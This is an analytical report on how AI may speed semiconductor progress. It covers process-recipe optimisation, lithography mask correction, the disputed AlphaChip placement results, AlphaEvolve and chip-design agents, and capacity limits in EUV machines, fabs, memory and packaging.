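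Combining the engineer with an algorithm halved the cost, but probably not the time. The engineers averaged four recipes per batch, so $105,000 paid for 84 recipes in about 21 batches. The algorithms tried one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each. If the engineer had spent $20,000 before the handover, on 16 recipes in four batches, the remaining $32,000 would have paid for 16 more batches, making 20 in all. If a batch takes the same time however many recipes it contains, the combination would finish only slightly sooner than the engineer alone. An algorithm that proposed several recipes at once might be faster, although it would choose each one with less information.

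The study tested one etching step in a simulator, with one engineer as the benchmark. In a later talk on the study, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a team member conceded that the simulator was "not precisely predictive". The best moment for the handover was also clear only in hindsight, so a real team would have to guess it.

### Automated process development since 2023

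According to Lam Research's *AI for IC process technology development* (2023), the company was already applying the lessons from this result to its own development work. Lam doesn't say in it how much money or time this saved.

A follow-up paper with a Lam co-author, *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025), reports a far larger gain. Its system uses one neural network trained to imitate the etching machine and a second trained to work backwards from the desired hole to the settings. The system met the target in five iterations, compared with at least 20 for the earlier combination and 84 for the senior engineer.

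I wouldn't use the ratio of 84 to 5 in a forecast. Gu and colleagues ran their system on simulated data and took the other two numbers from the 2023 paper, so the three methods weren't tested on the same task. The count of five iterations also excludes the data needed to train the model that imitates the machine. For a new process, somebody would have to collect those data on real wafers, at more than $1,000 an experiment.

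Other groups are working with physical processes. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the laser that cuts a finished wafer into chips. Four of the researchers work for the toolmaker ASM Pacific Technology. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* draws a simple strategy from a self-driving laboratory's search for good films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. A person who followed the strategy without an algorithm nearly matched the machine's best film in 58 runs. This could help because, as Kanarik and colleagues point out, engineers may be reluctant to accept recipes they can't explain.

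Toolmakers are nevertheless building more laboratories. In August, Lam Research (2026) announced that it would spend over $3 billion in five years to raise the number of experiments it can run, already over a million a year, by more than 50 per cent. It also claims that process development in recent work with customers was 2.5 times faster in the best case, which it credits to its network of laboratories and shared data as well as AI. If algorithms could halve the experiments that each process needs, they would free as much capacity as doubling the laboratories. Lam knows more than most about whether algorithms can do this, and it still expects to need the new laboratories.

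### Computing the mask, and measuring the wafer

AI is easier to apply to lithography, the printing of patterns on a wafer, because much of the work is already calculation. Light blurs as it passes through the mask that carries the pattern, so engineers distort the mask to make the printed shapes come out right. Their correction recipes can contain thousands of lines of special rules, and a rule that fixes one spot may spoil another.

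*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to a language model, which edits the recipe, runs a commercial lithography simulator, and records what it has learned before the next attempt. The team measured the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position in each of 20 small test areas. After ten attempts, the average of these distances fell from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres in the layer that forms the gates and from 22.1 to 15.7 in the first layer of metal wiring. Bayesian optimisation lowered the averages only to 17.9 and 21.8, partly because it could adjust existing settings but not write new rules.

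These are impressive improvements on the starting recipe. No engineer took part, so it is unknown how they compare with what an experienced engineer would achieve. The layouts came from a freely available design kit for 45-nanometre chips, a generation that Intel put into production in 2007, and nobody printed a wafer.

Li and colleagues also repeated the task with six other language models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. All six improved the recipes, but none did as well as the fairly small open model that the team had used first. The comparison wasn't fair, because some of the six ran with reasoning switched off or turned low. The result is still a small clue about the feedback loop, since it suggests that the tools and records around a model can matter more here than the choice of model.

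The best evidence from a working chipmaker comes from a vendor's announcement. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its software improves the cost-effectiveness or cycle time of TSMC's lithography calculations by 20 to 50 per cent compared with ordinary processors. It also claims that chemistry simulations for new chip materials run 50 times faster on average. Much of this is faster computing rather than AI, but it still belongs in the loop because better chips are directly speeding up chip development. However, if chemistry simulations take up a tenth of the time in a materials project, making them 50 times faster speeds up the project by only 11 per cent.

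AI can also help measure wafers. In virtual metrology, software predicts a feature's thickness or width from the machine's sensor readings, so engineers need fewer slow physical measurements. TSMC feeds hundreds of thousands of process parameters into machine-learning models, and NVIDIA credits this with a "significant reduction in process variation" but gives no figure. Without that figure or the number of measurements TSMC now skips, an assessor can't estimate this link's elasticity.

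### What simulation can replace

Simulation is most useful early on. It can rule out poor materials, give engineers a better first recipe, and suggest why a device fails, as it did with Intel's silicon gates. It can also replace most of the trial and error in mask correction, although the final mask still has to print properly on a wafer.

Prediction becomes less reliable as tolerances tighten. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to keep needing new data near the target, where the process settings interact in complicated ways. It is also hard to predict how a new material will behave inside a finished device. In February, Lam Research (2026) agreed to work with the French institute CEA-Leti, which will measure new materials inside complex device structures to find integration problems.

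Simulation can help with some yield learning. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* describes a simulated copy of a memory-chip process that lets engineers find systematic failures with fewer wafer experiments. But they must first calibrate the copy against real wafers, and it can't reveal a contamination source that nobody has included in the simulation.

Reliability tests are the hardest to shorten. Engineers already speed them up by running chips hot. In a common model, the ageing rate rises by a factor of

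exp[(E/k_B) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)],

where the temperatures are in kelvin, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and E is the energy barrier to whatever wears the material out. Take a chip that will run at 55°C and a test at 125°C. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, the chip ages 78 times faster in the test, so 47 days can stand in for ten years. If E is really 0.5, it ages only 22 times faster, and the same 47 days cover less than three years.

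For a new material, engineers have to measure E by ageing samples at several temperatures. They can't speed this up by using much higher temperatures, because a much hotter chip may fail in a way it never would in use. AI could help them choose the tests and spot early signs of wear. Simulation could replace the tests only after it had predicted the ageing of similar materials well enough for customers to trust it, and building that record would take years of testing.

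Customer qualification also depends on trust. Intel designed and made its own processors, so it could commit its next generation to the new transistor alone, while TSMC also has to convince its customers.

### How much of the gain comes from materials

No published estimate seems to separate how much of the recent gains in AI chips came from new materials and how much from design, number formats and packaging. The high-k case gives an idea of the gain from one materials change. Intel's new transistors could carry 25 per cent more current than the previous generation with the same leakage between source and drain (the transistor's two ends), or cut that leakage more than fivefold with the same current.

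Even these gains didn't come from materials alone. The transistors were also smaller, and the same process included strained silicon and nine layers of copper wiring (Mistry, Allen and colleagues, *A 45nm Logic Technology with High-k + Metal Gate Transistors*). Bohr and colleagues write that Intel could have kept shrinking its transistors without the new materials, but that the result would have been little better than before and used more power.

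This makes a share hard to define. If a new material and a new design each double a chip's speed, the chip becomes four times faster, and removing either change halves that speed. Each change could therefore be credited with half the final speed, or with two thirds of the improvement. Assessing the feedback loop requires knowing how much worse a given year's chips would be if materials research had advanced one per cent less. Nobody has measured that either, so any calculation of the loop's gain still has to assume a value for the materials link.

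## Judging what AI adds to chip design

Chip designers do most of their work on computers, so AI can speed them up without waiting for a furnace or an ageing test. But a better design is useful to an AI company only once a fab has made the chip. Most published speed-ups also cover only one stage of a long process.

### From specification to working chip

| Stage | What engineers do | What checks the work | Published time |
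|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Choose the calculating units, the memory and the connections between them | Software models, fed with guesses about future use | Seldom published |
| Logic code | Write code that describes what the circuit does at each tick of its clock | Software | Four to six months, including verification |
| Verification | Test or prove that the code does what the specification demands | Software | Up to five weeks for one round |
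| Physical layout | Place the components and route the wires | Software, with runs of days to weeks | Several weeks per block |
| Tape-out | Send the finished layout to the fab | Software, before sending | A single event |
| First silicon | Test the first chips | The chips themselves | Usually several months, including manufacture |

These times come from different companies and projects, so they can't be added together to make a schedule. Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026) reports figures for code and verification that come from design-software companies. For the whole design, Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* gives 18 to 36 months for the most advanced chips and 12 to 24 months for older types. Sequoia has invested in Ricursive, which promises to make design faster, so it has a reason to stress how slow design is.

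Logic code suits AI best because a simulator can quickly return a pass or a fail. Layout is harder, since engineers have to trade speed against power and area. For architecture, Google's *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) points out that designers have to guess what AI models will need two to five years ahead. No simulator can check that guess.

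After tape-out, engineers wait for the fab to make the first chips. If those chips have a serious fault, the engineers have to correct the design, order new masks and wait again.

### How AlphaChip places blocks

AlphaChip, Google's system for part of the layout stage, is the most disputed example of AI in chip design and probably the best known.

A chip consists of dozens of blocks. Each block contains macros, which are large components such as memory, and up to millions of standard cells, which are tiny logic circuits. AlphaChip divides a block into a grid and places one macro at a time, starting with the largest. At each step, a neural network takes in the connections between components and the positions of the macros already placed, then picks a free spot on the grid. After the last macro, a simpler program adds the standard cells in clusters, treating the wires as springs that pull connected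 parts together.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries many layouts, gets a score for each, and gradually changes in ways that raise the score. A commercial design tool would give the most trustworthy score, but it can take over a day to evaluate one layout, and the network needs hundreds of thousands of examples. Google therefore uses a quick substitute based on crowding and estimated wire length. For each set of connected components, the length estimate is

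(max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1),

where x and y are grid positions. If a wire joins components at (2, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 7), the estimate is 4 + 5 = 9.

AlphaChip can also train on other blocks first, which is called pre-training. Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that this made it better and faster on blocks it had not trained on. It produced layouts in under six hours, while human experts using the best existing tools took several weeks per block. The team published the work in *Nature* in 2021, claiming that AlphaChip's layouts were "superior or comparable" to people's on all key metrics, including power, performance and area.

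Google then used the layouts in its own AI chips (TPUs). *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in the v5p in September 2021 and 25 in Trillium in October 2022. According to Google's figures, reported in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, wire length was 3.2 per cent shorter than in human experts' layouts for the v5e and 6.2 per cent shorter for Trillium.

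Shorter wires tend to save power and time, but a 6.2 per cent cut in wire length does not make a chip 6.2 per cent faster. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* also claims that AlphaChip sped up the design cycle. Both gaps between tape-outs were 13 months, so the dates show no speed-up. Google may plan to release chips at that pace, in which case any time saved in layout would have gone into other work.

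### Failed replications, and a reply

Critics argue that simulated annealing, an old method, does better. The program makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. It also accepts some changes for the worse, but fewer as it runs. In 2022 another group at Google wrote that a well-implemented version of this method beat AlphaChip. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, reported similar results in 2023. Igor Markov, a co-author of the Google critique, then combined the two studies in an article in which he accused AlphaChip's developers of cherry-picking and misreporting in their *Nature* paper, which they deny.

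Goldie and colleagues replied that the San Diego team had not run their method properly. The team had skipped pre-training, stopped training too early, collected practice layouts with 26 parallel programs instead of 512, and used designs for older 45- and 12-nanometre processes. On one public processor design, AlphaChip without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained version achieved in six. They added that a Google committee had found the internal critique unsupported by its data, that *Nature* had investigated the paper and upheld it, and that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

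The technical objections were reasonable, and the San Diego team ran new tests to address them. This time the team started from Google's pre-trained model, ran 256 collection programs, doubled the recommended amount of training, and added 7-nanometre designs. A journal accepted the revised study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), in December 2025.

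AlphaChip still did poorly. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven of nine cases. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs, taking less than 12 hours for each. On one of these designs, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, annealing about 900, and a commercial tool fewer than three. The commercial tool's wires were 30 per cent shorter than AlphaChip's.

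AlphaChip did better than annealing on one measure of timing, the total amount by which signals arrive late. It won in six of the nine cases according to the study's text, but in five according to the results table.

The team also checked whether AlphaChip's quick score predicts the quality of the finished layout. For 30 layouts with good scores, the score's rank correlation was 0.40 with final wire length but only 0.09 with the timing measure (zero means no relationship). Goldie and colleagues had answered an earlier version of this criticism by noting that machine learning often works with scores only weakly related to the real goal, as when language models learn by guessing the next word. That is fair as a general point, but at a correlation of 0.09, a better score barely predicts whether signals will arrive on time.

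### What is still in dispute

The main open question is whether AlphaChip beats the best alternatives on Google's own blocks, which only Google has. The strongest evidence for AlphaChip is a blind internal study from May 2020. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 with three ties, and another 15 to 1 with four ties. Its layouts also came first more often than those by human experts.

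This was a good way to run a comparison, but the blocks are secret and Google can't name the tools because their licences forbid it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM that people can't say Google's claims are wrong, but that Google could have published results on public benchmarks. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction.

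The value of pre-training is also unsettled. In the San Diego tests, it didn't make training faster on the small designs, and the team's own pre-training failed when they used more varied examples. But pre-training let AlphaChip handle a design with 532 macros that training from scratch had failed on. Pre-training might work better with Google's much larger private collection of blocks.

Other researchers still treat expert-level placement as a goal. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that AlphaChip learns slowly from each example and proposes learning a score from human experts' layouts instead.

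AlphaChip clearly makes layouts good enough for Google's production chips. Its contribution to the loop is the improvement over what Google would have used otherwise, which might have been a commercial tool that finishes in minutes on ordinary processors. An assessor therefore shouldn't count "weeks to six hours" or 6.2 per cent as that contribution.

### AlphaEvolve works on several links at once

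AlphaEvolve, another Google system, improves computer code. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) and Google Cloud report separate results for three parts of the loop:

| Part of the loop | Reported result | Has to wait for new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip circuits | A more efficient arithmetic circuit for a coming TPU | Yes |
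| Data-centre scheduling | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered, on average | No |
| Training code | One heavily used calculation 23% faster, and Gemini's training time 1% shorter | No |

All these figures come from Google. The two for training code illustrate Amdahl's law: speeding up a calculation by 23 per cent shortens training by only 1 per cent if that calculation took about 5 per cent of the training time.

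If Google devotes the usual share of the recovered capacity to training, the scheduling and training results together give about 1.7 per cent more training from the same chips (1.007/0.99). This modest gain, which required no new fab, equals about three weeks of hardware progress at the 35 per cent a year that Bloom and colleagues assumed for chips.

The circuit result is harder to value. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the circuit, and TPU designers checked that it still worked correctly. Neither this account nor Google's includes a figure for how much the whole chip improved. Google Cloud says the change "accelerated the design" of the next TPUs, but a more efficient circuit improves the chip and does not necessarily shorten the time needed to design it.

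The effect on the feedback loop depends on whether AlphaEvolve can keep finding such gains, and there is some sign that it can. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a regular tool in TPU design and reports that it took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small store of fast memory), a task that had previously taken people months. Further gains of about 1.7 per cent each year would slightly increase the pace of progress, while a single gain would make every later advance arrive three weeks earlier without changing the pace after that.

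### Design agents in 2026

Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA dominate chip-design software, and all three now offer AI agents. An agent runs the design tools, reads the results and decides what to try next. The older tools still check its work, which is sensible because a language model can write convincing code that is wrong.

Tom's Hardware collected the claimed speed-ups and found that every one came from a vendor or a customer. Some of the main ones are:

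| Company | Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys, March | 2 times faster, up to 5 in select cases | Specification to verified code, against a team effort of four to six months |
| Cadence, June | Over 40 times faster | One five-week validation loop, cut to under a day |
| Synopsys, July | Up to 50 times faster | Time to validated code, against its own tools without agents |
| Synopsys, July | 25 to 40% | Debugging time, in early evaluations |
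| Fujitsu, September | 10 to 30% | Productivity in writing logic code |
| Empyrean, September | Four weeks cut to one | One circuit-layout task |

The claimed factor of two is the most useful for judging the loop because it covers design from specification to verified code. The factors of 40 and 50 concern validation, where agents can run hundreds of simulations at once. The 40 may also be partly a forecast, since Express Computer's *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design, powered by NVIDIA* (2026) says that each Nvidia engineer "will use" the agents in this way.

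Other customer figures measure effort rather than elapsed time. ETN's *Cadence tuo tekoälyagentit sirujen suunnitteluun* reports that Altera's verification work fell to about a tenth of its previous level in some blocks. If other blocks still take as long as before, the chip won't tape out any sooner. The same article reports that Tenstorrent, a designer of AI chips, completed formal verification (checking by mathematical proof) up to four times faster during a three-month trial.

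Catching more faults could matter more than checking faster. Synopsys claims that its agents also improve coverage, the share of a design's behaviour that the tests exercise, by 20 per cent. Suppose half of all chips need a second tape-out, which adds six months (both figures are invented). If agents caught enough faults to cut that to a quarter of chips, they would save an average of 1.5 months per chip without speeding up any stage.

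Gains are smaller in layout. A Cadence manager told Tom's Hardware that some tools run for days or weeks, and an agent can't choose its next step until the tool has finished. The agent can run several experiments at once, but then it needs more computers.

Start-ups have gone further in automating whole designs. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an agent that turned a 219-word specification into the layout of a complete processor in 12 hours. By their own estimate, the processor performs about as well as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. The layout is 70 micrometres across, so more than 100,000 copies would fit on a large AI chip.

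The first agent's result is still remarkable for 12 hours of work without human help. A follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), reports that a newer version designed an accelerator for running AI models in 80 hours. It also notes that the first agent reasoned poorly about architecture and timing and needed a very precise specification. Some people in the industry suspected that the underlying language models had been trained on similar open-source processor designs. Both reports describe layouts, not tests of manufactured chips.

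Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work, founded Ricursive Intelligence, in which Sequoia invested. SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026) reports a valuation of $4 billion. DAC's *Ricursive*, the company's profile for a chip-design conference, mentions its founders' earlier research and its investors. These are reasons to take the company seriously, but not evidence of faster chip design.

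Synopsys plans to make Autopilot, its new platform with seven specialised agents, generally available by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). The most useful evidence of what such agents add would be the start and tape-out dates of comparable chips, some designed with agents and some without. No company seems to have published such a comparison.

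### If AI halved the design time

Suppose a company releases a new AI chip every 30 months and spends 18 of those months on design. If AI halves the design time, the cycle falls by 30 per cent to 21 months, and the company can produce about 1.43 times as many generations per decade.

The effect on yearly progress depends on how much each generation improves. If each chip is g times as good as the last and the cycle takes T months, the yearly improvement is g^(12/T) − 1.

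| Cycle | Gain per generation | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 2 times | 32% |
| 21 months | 2 times | 49% |
| 21 months | 1.8 times | 40% |
| 21 months | 1.62 times | 32% |
| 21 months | 1.5 times | 26% |

The gain per generation would probably shrink, because part of it comes from better manufacturing and memory, which improve on their own schedules. Suppose better design and better manufacturing contribute equally to the doubling, so each makes the chip 1.41 times as good. In 21 months, manufacturing would contribute a factor of only 1.27. If the design team still achieves 1.41, the new chip is 1.8 times as good as the last, and yearly progress rises from 32 to 40 per cent. If the design gain also shrinks with the time available, the new chip is 1.62 times as good and yearly progress stays at 32 per cent. If the company rushes and the new chip is only 1.5 times as good,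 yearly progress falls below 32 per cent.

The agents' reported gains would not halve the design time. Suppose the work from specification to verified code takes five of the 18 months, and agents do it twice as fast, as Synopsys claims. The cycle then falls from 30 months to 27.5. If each chip is still twice as good as the last, yearly progress rises from 32 to 35 per cent. Even if that work took no time, the cycle would last 25 months. To halve the design phase, AI would also have to speed up layout or architecture.

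Many chip companies overlap their projects, so a company might release a chip every year even though each one takes 30 months to develop. A shorter design phase therefore doesn't necessarily make releases more frequent, but it lets architects start later, when they know more about the AI models their chip will run. A chip that suits those models better can be a large improvement even if its release date stays the same.

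AI could also make design cheaper. Sequoia estimates that a 5-nanometre chip costs $450 million to $500 million to design, and that human labour makes up roughly 50 to 70 per cent of design costs. Halving the labour would cut the cost by 25 to 35 per cent. More companies could then afford chips specialised for particular AI models, but those chips would all compete for the same supply of wafers.

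## How fast fabs, machines and power supply can grow

Turning a finished chip design into a working server takes several kinds of factory. Fabs use lithography machines to make the chips. Some make logic chips, which do the calculating, and others make memory chips. A packaging plant joins the two, other factories build the packages into servers, and a data centre supplies the servers with electricity and cooling. In any year, the stage with the smallest capacity limits how many servers can start running.

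People in the industry often measure all of this by the power the chips draw when running, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| Stage | Capacity in 2026 | Expected growth | Time needed to add more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | About 65 of the most advanced machines a year | 30% in 2027, perhaps 30% more in 2028 | Four years to expand the optics factory |
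| Advanced logic wafers | Perhaps 150,000 a month at 3 nanometres | Too little to meet demand before 2028 | Two to three years to build a fab |
| Memory | Over 20% less than buyers want | Large new plants from late 2027 | Two years to build a fab, four to five to catch up |
| Packaging | About 106,000 wafers a month | 70 to 114% in 2027 | Seven to nine months for machines |
| Data centres | 20 to 30 gigawatts a year | Depends on chips and permits | Under a year |
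| Electricity | Gas turbines for about 60 gigawatts a year | Depends on orders and grid approvals | Varies with the site |

Public totals for servers are scarce, so the table leaves them out. The figures for logic wafers, data centres and turbines are rough.

### How many machines a gigawatt takes

The finest chip patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that print with it. In a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dylan Patel, who heads the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated how many of these machines it takes to make enough of Nvidia's latest AI chips, called Rubin, to draw one gigawatt of power.

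A gigawatt of Rubin needs about 55,000 wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process, 6,000 from an older process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time makes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 = 591,300 passes a year,

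so producing a gigawatt of chips a year keeps about 3.4 machines busy. Patel rounds this to 3.5.

The weak point in Patel's estimate is the speed of 75 wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives a speed of 230 wafers an hour for ASML's current model, and at that speed a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines. Patel's figure may be closer to practice, because machines seldom reach their rated speed in production and many of those in use are older and slower. But the two speeds differ threefold, so his estimate of the machines needed per gigawatt could still be far off.

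ASML (2026) expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines this year, up from 44 in 2025. It plans to raise capacity by about 30 per cent in 2027 and is studying another 30 per cent for 2028, which would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. But chip output depends on all the machines in use, and that number grows more slowly than shipments. Patel puts it at 250 to 300 before this year's deliveries. Starting from 275, and assuming nobody scraps any machines, the total would grow by about 25 per cent a year, to 340 at the end of 2026, 425 at the end of 2027 and 535 at the end of 2028.

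Patel expects about 700 machines by the end of the decade. He calculates that they could print 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants 52 gigawatts a year by then.

### Why EUV machines are slow to multiply

Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits each droplet of tin three times, the tin gives off EUV light, and mirrors guide the light to the wafer. The wafer and the plate that carries the pattern accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, yet successive layers must line up to within about three nanometres. ASML assembles the machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer, then rebuilds and tests it. According to Patel, this takes many months.

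The mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss SMT. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that only two sites in the world can produce the optical columns, and that ASML states in its annual report that Zeiss's capacity limits ASML's output.

Zeiss needs months to produce the mirrors, partly because it has to check them repeatedly. The company says it measures a mirror's surface several times during production, to a precision finer than a nanometre. The device that measures mirrors for ASML's High-NA machines weighs about 150 tonnes and sits in a vacuum chamber, so a company can't quickly add many such devices.

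Zeiss also cannot add space quickly. It broke ground at its main site in 2022, and staff moved into the first completed building in July 2026. ZEISS (2026) says the expansion adds about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. Some of ASML's planned growth therefore probably depends on a decision Zeiss made before most of the chip industry expected an AI boom.

Zeiss denies that it will hold ASML back. Van Gerven (2026) reports in *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* that the company told Bloomberg it can expand further if needed, and adds that Zeiss has been a bottleneck before. Patel is more pessimistic and guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people at Zeiss do this work. That number seems too low, since Zeiss says it has about 2,000 employees working on High-NA alone, but they may still be hard to replace or train.

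Fear of a glut has also slowed expansion. Chip companies remember earlier booms that ended badly, so each supplier plans for somewhat less than its customers ask for. This caution can fade quickly. In March, Patel expected ASML to make just over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion. By July, ASML was studying a plan that implies 110 in 2028, which would pass Patel's figure two years early. In October, it told investors that even this wouldn't fully meet demand and that it was looking for ways to expand further. Plans outgrew the forecast within four months, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a ceiling on compute.

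ASML also sells upgrades that raise the output of machines already in fabs. Many of these are software and take little machine time to install. In early 2027 it will introduce a model that handles 260 wafers an hour, about 13 per cent more than the current one.

### From a decision to a working fab

A new lithography machine needs a cleanroom. Patel estimates that a fab takes two to three years to build, compared with less than a year for a data centre.

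Two TSMC fabs allow a rough comparison of building times in Taiwan and the United States. The company broke ground on a large fab in Tainan in January 2018 and began volume production of 5-nanometre chips there in the second quarter of 2020, a little over two years later. It announced its first fab in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2020, started construction in April 2021 and reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about three and a half years after construction began and four and a half after the announcement. TSMC had experienced staff and suppliers near the Tainan site but was starting almost from nothing in Phoenix, so location alone doesn't explain the gap. TSMC blamed part of the Arizona delay on a shortage of skilled workers.

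First production isn't full output either. Engineers install the machines in stages, and they still have to raise the yield.

The building takes so long partly because it must be so clean. Patel says a fab replaces all its air every three seconds. He thinks Elon Musk, who plans an enormous fab in Texas called Terafab, could put up the cleanroom in a year or two. He doubts that Musk could learn to make advanced chips nearly as fast, because TSMC, Samsung and Intel have built up that knowledge over decades.

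Because lead times are so long, delaying investment can prolong chip shortages. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026), the AI building boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated in March that TSMC would be unable to meet demand for at least two years.

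TSMC has coped partly by giving AI a larger share of the wafers it already makes. SemiAnalysis puts AI's share of 3-nanometre output at just under 60 per cent in 2026 and expects 86 per cent in 2027. If phone companies gave up a quarter of their 3-nanometre wafers, Nvidia could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips. Shifting wafers to AI is much faster than building a fab, but it can't go on for long, because only 14 per cent of 3-nanometre output would be left to shift.

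Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that TSMC's two most advanced processes were still in short supply in September. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much new equipment as it had originally estimated.

### Will memory stay short until 2030?

AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as the same amount of ordinary memory, and the next generation may take nearly four times as much.

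SK Hynix, which makes over half of the world's HBM, expects a long memory shortage. In March, the chairman of its parent group said that the industry's wafer supply was more than 20 per cent below demand and that securing more wafers would take at least four to five years (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, 2026). In July, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the industry's history and that demand would exceed the company's capacity even beyond 2030 (CNA, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027*, 2026).

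In August, Kwak predicted that the shortage would last until the end of 2030. He was breaking ground on SK Hynix's first American plant, in Indiana, which he expects to be an important source of HBM by 2030, according to 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) reports that he also said he saw no sign of a coming glut. The company repeated the 2030 forecast in late October.

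Memory is certainly scarce now. In the third quarter, SK Hynix kept about 80 per cent of its revenue as operating profit. The company says the shortage will last until 2030, but it benefits when customers believe this, because customers who fear a shortage sign long contracts. The contracts themselves are better evidence than the forecast. They cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026), but they are little evidence of a shortage in 2030.

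The shortage could end sooner, partly because it began as an investment cycle. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, and Patel says they started again only three to six months after prices had risen. He expects meaningful new capacity in late 2027 or 2028, and both Samsung and the American company Micron have large plants due in 2028. If several companies finish fabs at about the same time, memory could suddenly go from scarce to plentiful, as it has before.

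Demand could also fall. Ganglani reports that SK Hynix's shares have fallen by just over half since the middle of the year, because investors fear that slow data-centre construction and doubts about returns will reduce spending on AI. Kwak's forecast depends on there being enough data centres to use the memory.

Lower sales of phones and computers could also free some memory for AI, but estimates of how much differ widely. Patel thinks smartphone sales might fall 27 per cent this year, from 1.1 billion to 800 million. The research firm Gartner forecast a fall of 8.4 per cent.

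### Packaging can grow faster than wafers

TSMC joins processors and HBM using a method called CoWoS, which places the chips side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon with very fine wiring that carries data between them. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates of just over 106,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027.

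Other estimates are lower. In July, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gave a figure of at least 200,000 a month, based on market rumours. 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* reports an analyst's forecast of 180,000 at the end of 2027 and 220,000 at the end of 2028. These figures mix yearly capacity with year-end capacity, so they aren't strictly comparable, but even the lowest is 70 per cent above the 2026 figure. ASML plans to raise its yearly output of EUV machines by 30 per cent over the same period.

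Packaging can expand this quickly because it is simpler than making chips, and the machines arrive within seven to nine months. Even so, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, described CoWoS capacity in July as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and it was still short in September.

One reason may be that the packages keep growing. Engineers measure them in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. TSMC now mass-produces packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 14 by 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026). By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 14 of the smaller interposers but only five of the larger ones. Some of that lost output is recovered because each larger package holds more chips, but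 doubling the number of wafers won't double the number of packages while packages keep growing.

Testing also takes up more capacity. Blackwell, Nvidia's current generation, reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the one before it, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long. If a test takes four times as long, a factory needs four times as many testing machines to maintain its output.

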